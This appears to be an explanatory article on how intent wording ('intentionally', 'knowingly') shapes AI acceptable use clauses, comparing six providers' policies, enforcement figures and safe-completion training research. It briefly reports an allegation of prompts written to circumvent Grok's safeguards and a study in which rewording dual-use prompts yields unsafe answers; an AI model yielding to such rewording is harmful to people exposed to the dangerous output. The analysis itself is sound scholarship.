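# Intent thresholds in AI acceptable use clauses

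## AI use clauses and the states of mind that law distinguishes

A use clause is a term in a policy, licence or contract that forbids or limits certain uses of an AI system. The company that supplies the system (the provider) usually writes the clause, and the person or organisation that accepts the terms (the customer) must follow it. Typical use clauses forbid malware, harassment, fraud, disinformation or the covert tracking of people. Some apply only if the customer intended the forbidden use or knew about it, while others apply regardless of the customer's state of mind. A clause's threshold is the least blameworthy state of mind that is enough for a breach. The vocabulary for thresholds comes mostly from criminal law, which by default requires fault, but use clauses are mostly contract terms, which can by default be breached without it.

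### The legal nature of a use clause

Most public use clauses appear in an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with a model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers make these policies binding by including them in their terms of service or in a model's copyright licence. Model cards, the information sheets that accompany many models, also list uses that the developer considers out of scope. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts, so a customer who ignores one is not in breach. Some commercial customers negotiate their own restrictions in contracts that are not public.

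Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. The overwhelming majority allow the provider, but not the user, to change the terms at any time. The rules for one product may also be spread across several documents. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) gives the example of a developer using Google's Gemini, who is subject to the Gemini API terms, broader terms for Google's APIs and a separate prohibited use policy. A word such as "intentionally" could appear in one of these documents but not another.

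The customer may be one person typing into a chatbot, or a company that builds a product on the model and sells it on (an integrator). Providers usually try to bind both. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, allow "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the company's usage policy. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains. Someone who copies a chatbot's output from a web page has promised the provider nothing. The same may hold for someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy of an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) from a page that carries no terms. How people agree also matters. The federal appeals court for the western United States enforces terms that a user must click to accept, but not terms that are merely posted somewhere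 on a site.

On its face, a use clause protects outsiders, such as the target of a scam or the person whose likeness appears in a fake nude image. It also protects the provider. Klyman describes acceptable use policies as a way of shifting responsibility and liability to users, and cites Meta's Llama licences, under which the user must cover the company against third-party claims. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, 2026) examines the terms of six services from the position of a European consumer and finds the same imbalance, with providers disclaiming any assurance about quality and users carrying the liability for outputs.

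Providers can respond to a breach in several ways. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes, Anthropic's wording now allows the company to "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists the consequences of a violation as termination under the Llama 4 licence, restricted use under the terms for Google's Gemma, and warnings or removal under the policy for Alibaba's Qwen.

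AI companies have rarely sued users for breaching their terms. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley wrote that no model creator had sought money or an injunction for such a breach. In July 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using its Grok model to make child sexual abuse material. In *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, Stanciuc (2026) described the case as the first of its kind. It is uncertain how such claims will fare. Henderson and Lemley doubt that providers own any copyright in model weights or outputs, and some courts refuse to let a contract create a copyright-like right where none exists. Henderson and Lemley nonetheless expect clauses on responsible use to survive more often than bans on competing with the provider, because a ban on impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy and has little to do with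 copying.

### Five owners and one false report

The *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute, contains the most influential American ordering of states of mind. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 1962, and many US states have copied parts of it. The code has no authority over contracts, but section 2.02 defines four terms to replace older words such as "maliciously" or "wickedly". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* notes that these older words had no fixed meaning.

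An invented case shows how these states of mind differ. The owner of a tenant-screening business uses an AI model to turn court records into short reports for landlords. The owner works alone, so no one else's state of mind matters. One report wrongly states that an applicant has a conviction for fraud. The owner reads it before sending it, knowing that this landlord rejects anyone with such a record, and the applicant loses the flat. Five different owners could send this same report, each with a different state of mind.

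A person acts purposely towards a result when their conscious object is to cause it. Adler told the model to add the conviction because he has a grudge against the applicant and wanted her to lose the flat.

A person acts knowingly when they are aware that a fact exists or that a result is practically certain. Brook has a letter from the court clearing the applicant and bears her no ill will, but sends the report uncorrected because fixing it would take an afternoon.

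A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Cole knows from past complaints that in about one report in twenty the model confuses people who share a name, and has switched off the birth date comparison to save time.

A person acts negligently when they should be aware of such a risk but are not. Dunn has never considered that the model might merge two people, although the page on Dunn's desk shows two different dates of birth.

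Ellis fits none of the four. Ellis compared the dates, telephoned the court and received confirmation from a clerk who was reading the wrong entry.

Because the Code deals with crime, it requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct for both of the lower states, recklessness and negligence. Ordinary negligence in civil law requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

Willful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Suppose Brook never saw the court's letter, but received an email from the applicant with the subject line "wrong person", guessed what it said, and deleted it unopened. Under section 2.02(7), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Brook therefore still counts as knowing that the report is wrong. Cole does not, because a general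 error rate of one in twenty is far below a high probability that this particular report is wrong.

No-fault rules set the lowest threshold, since a person breaks them by the act or its effect alone. The Code confines them to minor infractions and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended no-fault liability. Ellis would breach a no-fault use clause.

Under section 2.02(5), proof of a more blameworthy state of mind satisfies any lower requirement, so nobody escapes a rule against carelessness by showing that the harm was deliberate. If a clause prohibits false reports that cause an applicant to lose a home, and the threshold applies to every part of the clause, including the loss of the home, the owners divide as follows.

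| Threshold | Typical wording | Owners in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "intentionally", "for the purpose of" | Adler |
| Knowledge, including willful blindness | "knowingly" | Adler, Brook |
| Recklessness | "recklessly", "in disregard of the risk" | Adler, Brook, Cole |
| Negligence | "without reasonable care", "should have known" | Adler, Brook, Cole, Dunn |
| No fault | no mental word | all five |

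Only Adler is in the first row, because the clause covers the loss of the home as well as the false report. The Code treats awareness of a circumstance, such as a report's falsity, as enough for purpose, so a clause against intentional falsehood alone would also cover Brook. The row also depends on what "intentionally" means. The Code uses it as a synonym for "purposely", and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* uses it to name the highest level of culpability. Some courts also treat a result as intended when the person foresaw it as virtually certain. On that reading, Brook would join Adler in the first row, because Brook had no doubt that the applicant would lose the flat.

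### Act, circumstance and result

*Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) recounts how criminal law moved from looking for a single guilty mind (*mens rea*) behind an offence to recognising several (*mentes reae*). The Code accordingly splits an offence into conduct, circumstances and results, and each of these elements can have its own mental requirement.

In the screening case, the conduct is sending the report, the circumstance is that the report is false, and the result is the lost flat. All five owners knew that they were sending a report and what the landlord would do with it. Brook, Cole, Dunn and Ellis differ in their attitude to the report's falsity. Adler and Brook both knew that the report was false and differ only over the result, which Adler wanted and Brook accepted.

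A drafter who puts a word for a state of mind, such as "knows", into a clause therefore has to choose where it goes. If the clause has no such word and simply bars the customer from sending a false report that causes an applicant to lose a home, all five owners breach it. If it instead covers "a report that the customer knows to be false" and that causes an applicant to lose a home, only Adler and Brook breach it. But if it covers "a false report that the customer knows will cause an applicant to lose a home", then on a literal reading all five breach it again, including Ellis, who believed every word of the report. This version requires the customer to know that the applicant will lose a home, but not that the report is false.

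Drafters most often put "knowingly" right after "shall not", where its scope is least clear. "The customer shall not knowingly send a false report that causes an applicant to lose a home" could require the customer to know only that it is sending a report, or also that the report is false, or also that the applicant will lose a home. For crimes, section 2.02(4) of the Code applies a stated mental requirement to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears, and Hawaii's penal code does the same. Under that rule, only Adler and Brook breach the clause. A court need not read a contract this way, so a drafter who wants to require knowledge of falsity does better to put "knowingly" next to "false".

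### Contract law's no-fault default

Under section 2.02(3) of the Code, when a criminal law does not specify the state of mind for an element, the prosecution must show at least recklessness. When a contract does not specify a state of mind, none has to be shown. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law also from the American Law Institute, states that "Contract liability is strict liability" and that a party who fails to do what the contract requires owes damages "even if he is without fault".

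*In (Partial) Defense of Strict Liability in Contract* (Scott, 2009) argues that courts do apply strict liability at the core of contract law. A party who breaches is liable even if it took due care, except after some unexpected events whose risk the contract did not allocate. The doctrine of willful breach allows a court to award more against a party who broke the contract on purpose, but courts seldom use it. Scott drew on a sample of 110 cases, 29 of which depended on whether a buyer could recover a repair cost far above what the repair was worth to that buyer. A court applied the doctrine and awarded the larger sum only once.

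Other scholars object to the label. Eisenberg, in *The role of fault in contract law*, rejects the Restatement's sentence and argues that liability for nonperformance rests in significant part on the fault of breaking a promise without sufficient excuse. Cohen (1994), in *The Fault Lines in Contract Damages*, argues that the reason for a breach has always influenced how courts measure damages. Posner (2009), in *Fault in Contract Law*, finds a negligence-based system more attractive in some respects and sees traces of one in the cases.

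These objections mainly concern excuses, interpretation and the size of the award. They do less to weaken the narrower point that the default depends on, which is that a party who took every care and still broke the promise is in breach. According to Scott, even the firmest believers in fault concede this point. Ellis would have no defense to a claim under a plain clause against false reports, except the excuses that contract law allows anyone.

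Adding the word "intentionally" therefore changes a use clause more than it changes a criminal statute. If a statute names no state of mind, the word raises the requirement from recklessness to purpose. A plain clause against causing an applicant to lose a home through a false report would bind Brook, Cole, Dunn and Ellis, and adding the word releases all four. Copyright terms have been written both with and without a state-of-mind requirement. Newman and Sawicki found that users frequently promise not to infringe anyone's copyright, and that those who break the promise "even unwittingly" can owe the provider compensation. Henderson and Lemley record that Midjourney, an image-generation company, once threatened to collect its losses only from a user who "knowingly" infringed. Midjourney has since dropped the term.

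A clause without an adverb such as "knowingly" may still require fault. Many use clauses forbid using a model "to" do something, and a customer can argue that "to" means "in order to", which would make the customer's purpose relevant. Verbs such as "deceive" or "harass" can also imply intent. A court therefore has to decide what the customer promised before it can hold the customer strictly liable for breaking that promise.

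### Forbidden harms and harms a provider can act on

An intent threshold first determines which harms a clause forbids. The applicant loses the same flat in all five cases, but if the screening clause covers only false reports sent in order to cost an applicant a home, four of the five reports are not violations, and the provider has no grounds under that clause even to issue a warning.

Even when a clause forbids a harm, the provider's ability to act on it depends partly on proof. Adler's instruction to invent a conviction would appear in the provider's logs, but Brook's letter from the court and Cole's reasons for switching off a check would not. In the Grok case, xAI alleges in its complaint, quoted by the California broadcaster KEYT, that generating the images was a breach. It also accuses the defendant of writing "misleading" prompts to "circumvent" safeguards. That second allegation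 would matter a great deal under a clause limited to intentional misuse, but much less under one that forbids the images outright. With open-weight models, the evidence may never reach the provider because, as Klyman notes, customers often run them on their own machines, where the developer has few ways to monitor use.

A provider can also write a broad prohibition and base its response on the user's state of mind. Criminal law does something similar when it grades one offence by culpability, and Cohen's account of damages suggests a similar approach for contracts. Dunn might then receive a warning and Adler a ban, although both broke the same clause. A provider might want this latitude for cases like Klyman's example of self-harm content, where holding users responsible makes sense for people who spread such content maliciously, but not for a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help.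 However, customers would then depend on the provider's discretion, which has tended to be opaque. In an earlier post, Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

Knowledge thresholds can also apply to the provider's own duties. California's AI Transparency Act, which Henderson and Lemley discuss, requires certain providers to oblige their licensees to preserve a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has removed that ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The statute's wording makes this duty depend on what the provider actually knows, rather than what it should have noticed.

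## Where public AI policies mention intent, and how providers judge it

Most prohibitions in public AI policies don't mention the user's state of mind. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, has 88 prohibitions that apply to all users. Three of them use "intentionally" or "with the intent of". Another 15 to 20, depending on how one counts, contain a purpose phrase such as "in order to mislead" or "designed to". The rest name only an activity, such as distributing malware or promoting spam.

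OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, do not use "intentionally" or "knowingly". The closest wording is a ban on "malicious or abusive cyber activity", a ban on "attempts" to compromise people's privacy, and a rule against using outputs to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. The company does use mental terms in other documents. Its *Service terms* (2026), for example, promise to cover API customers against intellectual property claims, but not if the customer or its end users "knew or should have known" of the infringement, which is negligence wording.

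### Six policies compared

The other four policies are older. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) governs an open-weight model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), applies its Responsible AI Policy to all the AI services it provides, including other companies' models. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers the Google products that refer to it. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, last revised in April 2025, binds business customers.

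The table sorts examples from each policy by their explicit wording. Some entries in the first column, such as harassment, may still imply an aim.

| Policy | No mental word | Purpose phrase | "Intentionally", "intent" or "known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | malware; false health information; tracking people without consent | fake personas "in order to mislead"; behaviour "designed to suppress voter turnout" | "intentionally conceal the sponsorship"; "Intentionally bypass" guardrails; deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm" |
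| OpenAI | "circumventing our safeguards"; harassment; academic dishonesty | training models "intended as alternatives" to OpenAI's | none |
| Meta (Llama 4) | malware; harassment; infringing others' rights | content "intended to incite or promote violence" | "Intentionally deceive or mislead others"; "intentionally circumvent" restrictions; "known dangers" |
| AWS | violating privacy; depicting people without consent; harassment | none | "intentional disinformation or deception"; "intentionally circumvent safety filters" |
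| Google | phishing; hate speech; circumventing safety filters | impersonation and misleading claims "in order to deceive" | none |
| Microsoft | any use that "can inflict harm"; social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | detecting AI labels "with the purpose of removing or altering them" | "intentionally misinform"; "with the intent to manipulate"; "intentionally deceptive" content |

Intent words appear mostly in clauses on deception, hidden sponsorship, circumventing safeguards and disclosing dangers. Of AWS's seven prohibitions, the two that use "intentional" or "intentionally" concern deception and safety filters. Google uses "in order to deceive" in four of the five items in its section on misleading activities and nowhere else. Meta's Llama 4 policy keeps the wording on deception and known dangers from the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and adds a clause on circumvention, which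 includes "intentionally".

Mentions of intent probably cluster in these areas because honest mistakes and deliberate wrongs look alike there. Someone who has misread a study can publish the same false claim as a liar, and a user can get past a safety filter by accident. But hardly anyone generates sexual images of children by mistake, so a provider loses little by banning them regardless of intent.

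Rules that require precautions usually don't mention the user's state of mind either. These include the rules on human review of high-stakes decisions and Anthropic's rule that users are responsible for their AI agents' actions. Government customers may have different terms. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for some of them, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon has its own surveillance clause.

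### What the intent words exclude

Whether someone has breached a use clause can depend on whose AI model they used. One example is a man who sincerely but wrongly believes that a common vaccine causes infertility, uses a model to write a leaflet about it, and hands out copies at a school gate.

He has not breached Meta's clause on deception, because he is not trying to deceive anyone. For the same reason, he has not breached the AWS ban on "intentional disinformation or deception" or Google's ban on misleading claims about harmful health practices, which applies only to claims made "in order to deceive". OpenAI bans "deceit", which normally implies dishonesty. Anthropic, however, bans creating or disseminating "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues" and does not mention what the user believes, so its ban, read literally, covers the leaflet.

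Microsoft's position is less clear. Its code prohibits content that is "intentionally deceptive" and likely to harm the public interest, "including deceptive or untrue content relating to health". The leaflet is untrue but not intentionally deceptive, so the man breaches this rule only if the words after "including" stand on their own, rather than just giving examples of intentional deception. He may breach the code anyway, because another line forbids using the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society".

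Policies often contain overlapping clauses, which weaken the protection of an intent requirement because a provider that cannot prove intent under one clause can often rely on another. Meta lists defamatory content under the heading "Intentionally deceive or mislead others", which seems to exclude a blogger who publishes a false accusation that she believes. But an earlier item in the policy forbids content that violates any third party's rights and does not require intent, and in many places the victim of a false accusation can sue even if the writer believed it.

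Meta's heading is also ambiguous. The list beneath it includes spam, which can be honest, as when a plumber emails accurate prices to 10,000 strangers. Meta may mean that the listed activities always count as intentional deception, or that they break the rule only when done to deceive.

Under Anthropic's sponsorship rule, users may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal" who is paying for content that aims to influence public opinion. Because "intentionally" comes after "misrepresent", it does not obviously apply to it. An agency that forgets to name its client has not intentionally concealed anything, but one that names the wrong client by mistake has arguably misrepresented the sponsorship.

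In clauses about safeguards, requiring intent exempts people who get past a filter by accident, such as a novelist whose story drifts into material the model would normally refuse to write. Anthropic also states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The requirement does not exempt people with good motives, because a researcher who defeats a filter to find out how well it works still does so intentionally. Providers deal with such researchers through permission instead. Anthropic's ban applies only to people without its prior authorisation, Microsoft allows testing under its own rules for penetration tests, and OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing".

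"Known" works differently, because it limits a duty to disclose. Llama 4 customers must tell end users about "any known dangers" of their system. A company that tests its Llama-based medication app and finds that it sometimes doubles a dose must tell its users, but this clause requires no disclosure if the company never ran the test and so doesn't know of the danger.

The phrase "designed to" can shift attention from the user's intent to the tool's purpose. Anthropic forbids installing tools "designed to intercept communications" without the system owner's authorisation. A technician might install such a tool on a client's network without asking, only to trace a fault. The aim is harmless, but the tool is still designed to intercept communications. A provider can find out what a tool does by reading its code, which is usually easier than finding out what a person wanted.

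Microsoft bars customers from exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation "with the objective, or the effect," of materially distorting that person's behaviour in a harmful way. The effect is enough, so if a loan app pushes confused elderly users into debt, Microsoft need not prove that anyone planned it. Microsoft says it worded its code of conduct to fit emerging regulation such as the EU AI Act, whose ban on exploiting vulnerabilities uses nearly the same words.

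### Consent and permission in place of intent

Providers often separate acceptable from unacceptable uses without referring to the user's state of mind. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules depend largely on whether the system's owner authorised the work. Google's privacy rule depends on consent, and its policy allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Anthropic exempts parody and satire from its impersonation rule if the user clearly discloses them.

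These tests are easier to apply than tests of intent, because a provider can ask to see a signed authorisation. They are also stricter on people who make honest mistakes. A security tester who misreads her contract and scans a server outside its scope lacks authorisation even though she believes she has it, and the rule's wording makes no exception for that belief. She would not be in breach if Anthropic had prohibited only work that the tester "knows to be unauthorised".

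### Inferring a purpose from prompts and accounts

To apply a policy term that refers to intent, a provider has to work out what a user was trying to do from the text of the conversation, the account's history and whatever the customer has told it.

Sometimes a request makes its purpose more or less clear, as when a user asks for fifty restaurant reviews from fifty invented diners. Many requests are less clear, and then the pattern of use matters more than any one message. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review that looks for "activity and behavior that suggest misuse". For developers who build on its Gemini models, Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans followed by manual checks on projects that consistently look suspicious. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds user reports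 as another source of evidence.

Repetition is useful evidence of intent because accidents rarely repeat. One request for a stranger's home address may come from someone returning a lost wallet, but two hundred such requests in a week, all about women who have blocked the same man on social media, are much harder to explain innocently. Warnings add to the evidence, because a user who continues after one can no longer claim to have misunderstood the rule. Google notifies users when it confirms a violation and may restrict those who violate the policy repeatedly.

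Providers also ask customers about their plans. AWS customers agree to describe their intended uses on request. Microsoft limits some services to registered customers it has approved, and Anthropic runs verification programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. A description of a purpose is easy to write, so it proves little on its own. It becomes more useful when the provider can hold the customer to it. OpenAI's exceptions, for example, cover only the approved partner, use and conditions. A partner that departs from them has broken the terms whatever its reasons, so OpenAI doesn't need to establish its intent.

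Providers can act before they are certain of a violation. Anthropic's policy allows measures up to termination if the company suspects that a user may have violated it, and OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect people. Under such terms, the word "intentionally" protects a user less from losing an account than it would in a lawsuit, where the provider would have to prove the breach.

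When people with different aims send the same request, a provider can't tell them apart from the text alone. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. Requests like this are called dual-use because the answer serves both harmless and harmful ends. If 1,000 people send the same question and five of them plan to hurt someone, a provider with only the text has to treat all 1,000 alike. It can refuse and fail the 995 people with an innocent purpose, or answer fully and help the five as well.

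### From the user's intent to the model's answer

Developers enforce their policies partly through model training. Klyman notes that many developers describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, as a way to make models less likely to produce outputs that violate the policy. Until recently, this training mostly taught models when to refuse, so a model's response depended heavily on what the request implied about the user.

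*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. It illustrates the problem with two prompts to o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Both ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds slightly more threatening. The model answered the first in full and refused the second, although the answers would have been equally useful to someone planning an attack.

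The new method, safe-completion training, shifts the focus from the request to the answer. Its first stage trains the model on examples that show three ways to respond: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, the model produces answers to safety-related prompts and receives a reward for each one. Automated graders score the answer from 0 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two:

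reward = safety × helpfulness

In a hypothetical example, a detailed answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety gets 0.1 overall. A curt refusal that is perfectly safe but scores 0.1 for helpfulness also gets 0.1. A perfectly safe answer that scores 0.7 for helpfulness, because it offers general guidance and sensible alternatives, gets 0.7. The model therefore learns to be as useful as it can within the safety rules, without needing to decide what kind of person is asking.

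OpenAI also rewrote its internal rules on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A user who asks about car thieves' most effective strategies can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still counts if the user states it. When someone writes "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse even general information it would otherwise give.

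Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sampling four answers to each. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which also differ in design, data and general ability.

In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model gave warnings and alternatives instead of flatly refusing. From o3 to GPT-5, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, since some of GPT-5's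 larger gains may come from it being a stronger model.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and largely agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

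The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

An assessment that judges the answer still partly depends on intent. Yuan and colleagues sorted their test prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious ones from the text alone, and they acknowledge that such labels can be subjective. The new training also did not change the use clauses. A scammer who asks for help with a fraud and receives only general advice has still used the service for fraud, and OpenAI can close the account.

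### Later tests of safe completion

A year later, the approach looks useful but unreliable. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts to test it. Each set contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. Keeping the task the same while changing the apparent aim isolates the effect of intent. They ran the prompts on 20 models, including GPT-5.4, and had another model grade the answers.

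Small changes in wording often affected whether a model's answer was safe. On average, models answered all five versions safely for 53% of dual-use prompts and all five unsafely for 21%. For another 25%, some answers were safe and others were not. Someone with an innocent purpose may therefore get a safe or dangerous answer depending on how they phrase the question.

The results also cast doubt on a central idea of safe completion, that general answers are safe. Graders marked 58% of high-level answers to dual-use prompts as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. An overview without instructions can still reveal where a system is weak. When models replaced the request with a safer task and answered that one concretely, only 19% of the answers were unsafe.

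Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response was appropriate. Some models answered that no caution was needed. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, though it had given unsafe detail the first time. Better recognition of risky requests would not solve the problem for such a model, because it already recognises many of them.

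These percentages are rough. Other models wrote the prompts, which may not resemble what real users type, and the automated grader was least accurate on dual-use answers. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the grader differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points, while individual human raters differed from the average of the other raters by 0.56. The variation between rewordings is probably more reliable than the exact share of unsafe answers.

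Other researchers have kept more of the older approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still divides requests into those a model refuses and those it answers, but tries to make refusals more constructive. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) makes intent central again. It introduces AIMS, a dataset in which people labelled the intent behind each prompt, and reports that training on these labels improves classifiers that screen prompts for risk. The classifiers assess single prompts, so the result does not show how well they would judge intent over a long conversation.

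A provider can use both approaches, judging the answer when deciding what the model should say and the user's intent when deciding whether to close an account. Enforcing a clause that contains the word "intentionally" still requires judging the user's intent, however good the model's answers become.

### What providers disclose about enforcement

Providers disclose little about how they judge intent. Few leading developers explained their enforcement when Klyman wrote about it in 2024. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave 13 companies an average openness score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. Part of the fall may be because the centre replaced some indicators and made others stricter. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), treats enforcement methods and enforcement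 statistics as separate indicators, so a company can explain how it enforces its policies without revealing how often it does so.

Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals every six months. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

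| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The reports do not explain the jump. The two from 2025 mention only breaches of the usage policy, while both from 2026 also mention breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The broader description may have affected the comparison with 2025, but it cannot explain the rise between the last two periods because it applies to both of them.

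In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about one ban for every nine or ten appeals, up from about one for every thirty in the previous six months. It may have banned more people by mistake or reviewed appeals more generously. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, so the figures are little evidence of how many of the other bans were mistaken.

The figures also do not show how often intent mattered. Anthropic does not break down its bans by clause, so a ban for running a network of fake accounts may be counted the same as one for logging in from an unsupported country. The child safety figures are more detailed. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This method identifies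 the file without inferring why the user uploaded it.

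## Intention

In its narrowest sense, intention means purpose. Under section 2.02(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts purposely as to a result, or the nature of their conduct, if it is their "conscious object" to cause that result or engage in that kind of conduct. A person acts purposely as to a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, or believe or hope that it does. Suppose a clause forbids intentionally defrauding people over 80. A man who uses a cloned voice to trick a stranger out of her savings, hoping that she is over 80, acts purposely as to her age even though he doesn't know how old she is.

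A person can intend a result that is unlikely to happen. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 guidance on answering questions in the book*, written for law students, discusses a man who tries to kill someone by a method he thinks will probably fail. He still intends to kill. Similarly, a fraudster who sends 10,000 AI-written messages and expects two victims is trying to deceive every recipient. Under section 2.02(6), a purpose can also be conditional. If a clause forbids gathering medical records "with the intent to publish them", it covers a candidate who gathers a rival's records and plans to publish them only if the rival stays in the race.

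Purpose differs from motive, which is the reason for having that purpose. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* define purpose as a conscious desire and distinguish it from any ulterior motive. A campaigner who fakes a recording of a politician to mislead voters intends to mislead them, even if his ultimate motive is to improve schools.

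### Foreseen side effects

The harder cases involve harm that someone expects but doesn't want. Suppose a use clause forbids customers from "intentionally disrupting medical services". With a hosting firm's permission, a security company uses an AI agent to shut down a server that criminals use to control thousands of hijacked computers. The server also runs a clinic's appointment system, and the company's staff know that the shutdown will leave the clinic offline all weekend. They would rather avoid this, but they go ahead.

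If "intentionally" means purposely, the company has not breached the clause. One test is whether its plan would have failed if the clinic had stayed online, and it would not have. The company would have breached the clause if it had cut off the clinic to put pressure on a reluctant hosting firm, because the outage would then have been a step in the plan, and people intend the steps they choose as well as the final goal, even if they regret those steps.

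On the wider reading, which includes results foreseen as virtually certain, the company has breached the clause even though the outage was only a side effect. Lawyers call this oblique intention. The leading English authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son against something hard, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

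The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn explained that referring to substantial risk had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and that the right test was foresight of a virtual certainty. This test is only slightly wider than purpose. Lord Steyn accepted that it might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, since the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as a virtual certainty. If the security company had thought there was a 70% chance that the clinic used the server, it would not have intended the outage on either reading.

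*Woollin* doesn't settle what "intentionally" means in a contract. The case was about murder, and Lord Steyn assumed that the meaning of "intent" may vary even within criminal law. American drafters often use another term for foresight of a virtually certain result. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* describes an activist who blows up a factory that relies on child labour, practically certain that the night guard will die but preferring that he didn't. It classes this as knowledge, as the Model Penal Code would. A customer in the United States could therefore argue that a drafter who wanted to include known side effects would have written "knowingly".

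### Deliberate breach in contract law

Contract lawyers similarly dispute whether a party must intend the breach itself or only the act that amounts to one. In 2007, Hexion, a chemical company controlled by the private equity firm Apollo, agreed to buy its competitor Huntsman. The agreement capped Hexion's liability at $325 million unless it committed a "knowing and intentional breach". In June 2008, consultants told Hexion that the merged company would be insolvent, which put the bank loans for the purchase in doubt. The agreement gave Hexion two business days to warn Huntsman if it stopped believing in good faith that it could get the money. Hexion gave no warning, and later sued to get out of the deal.

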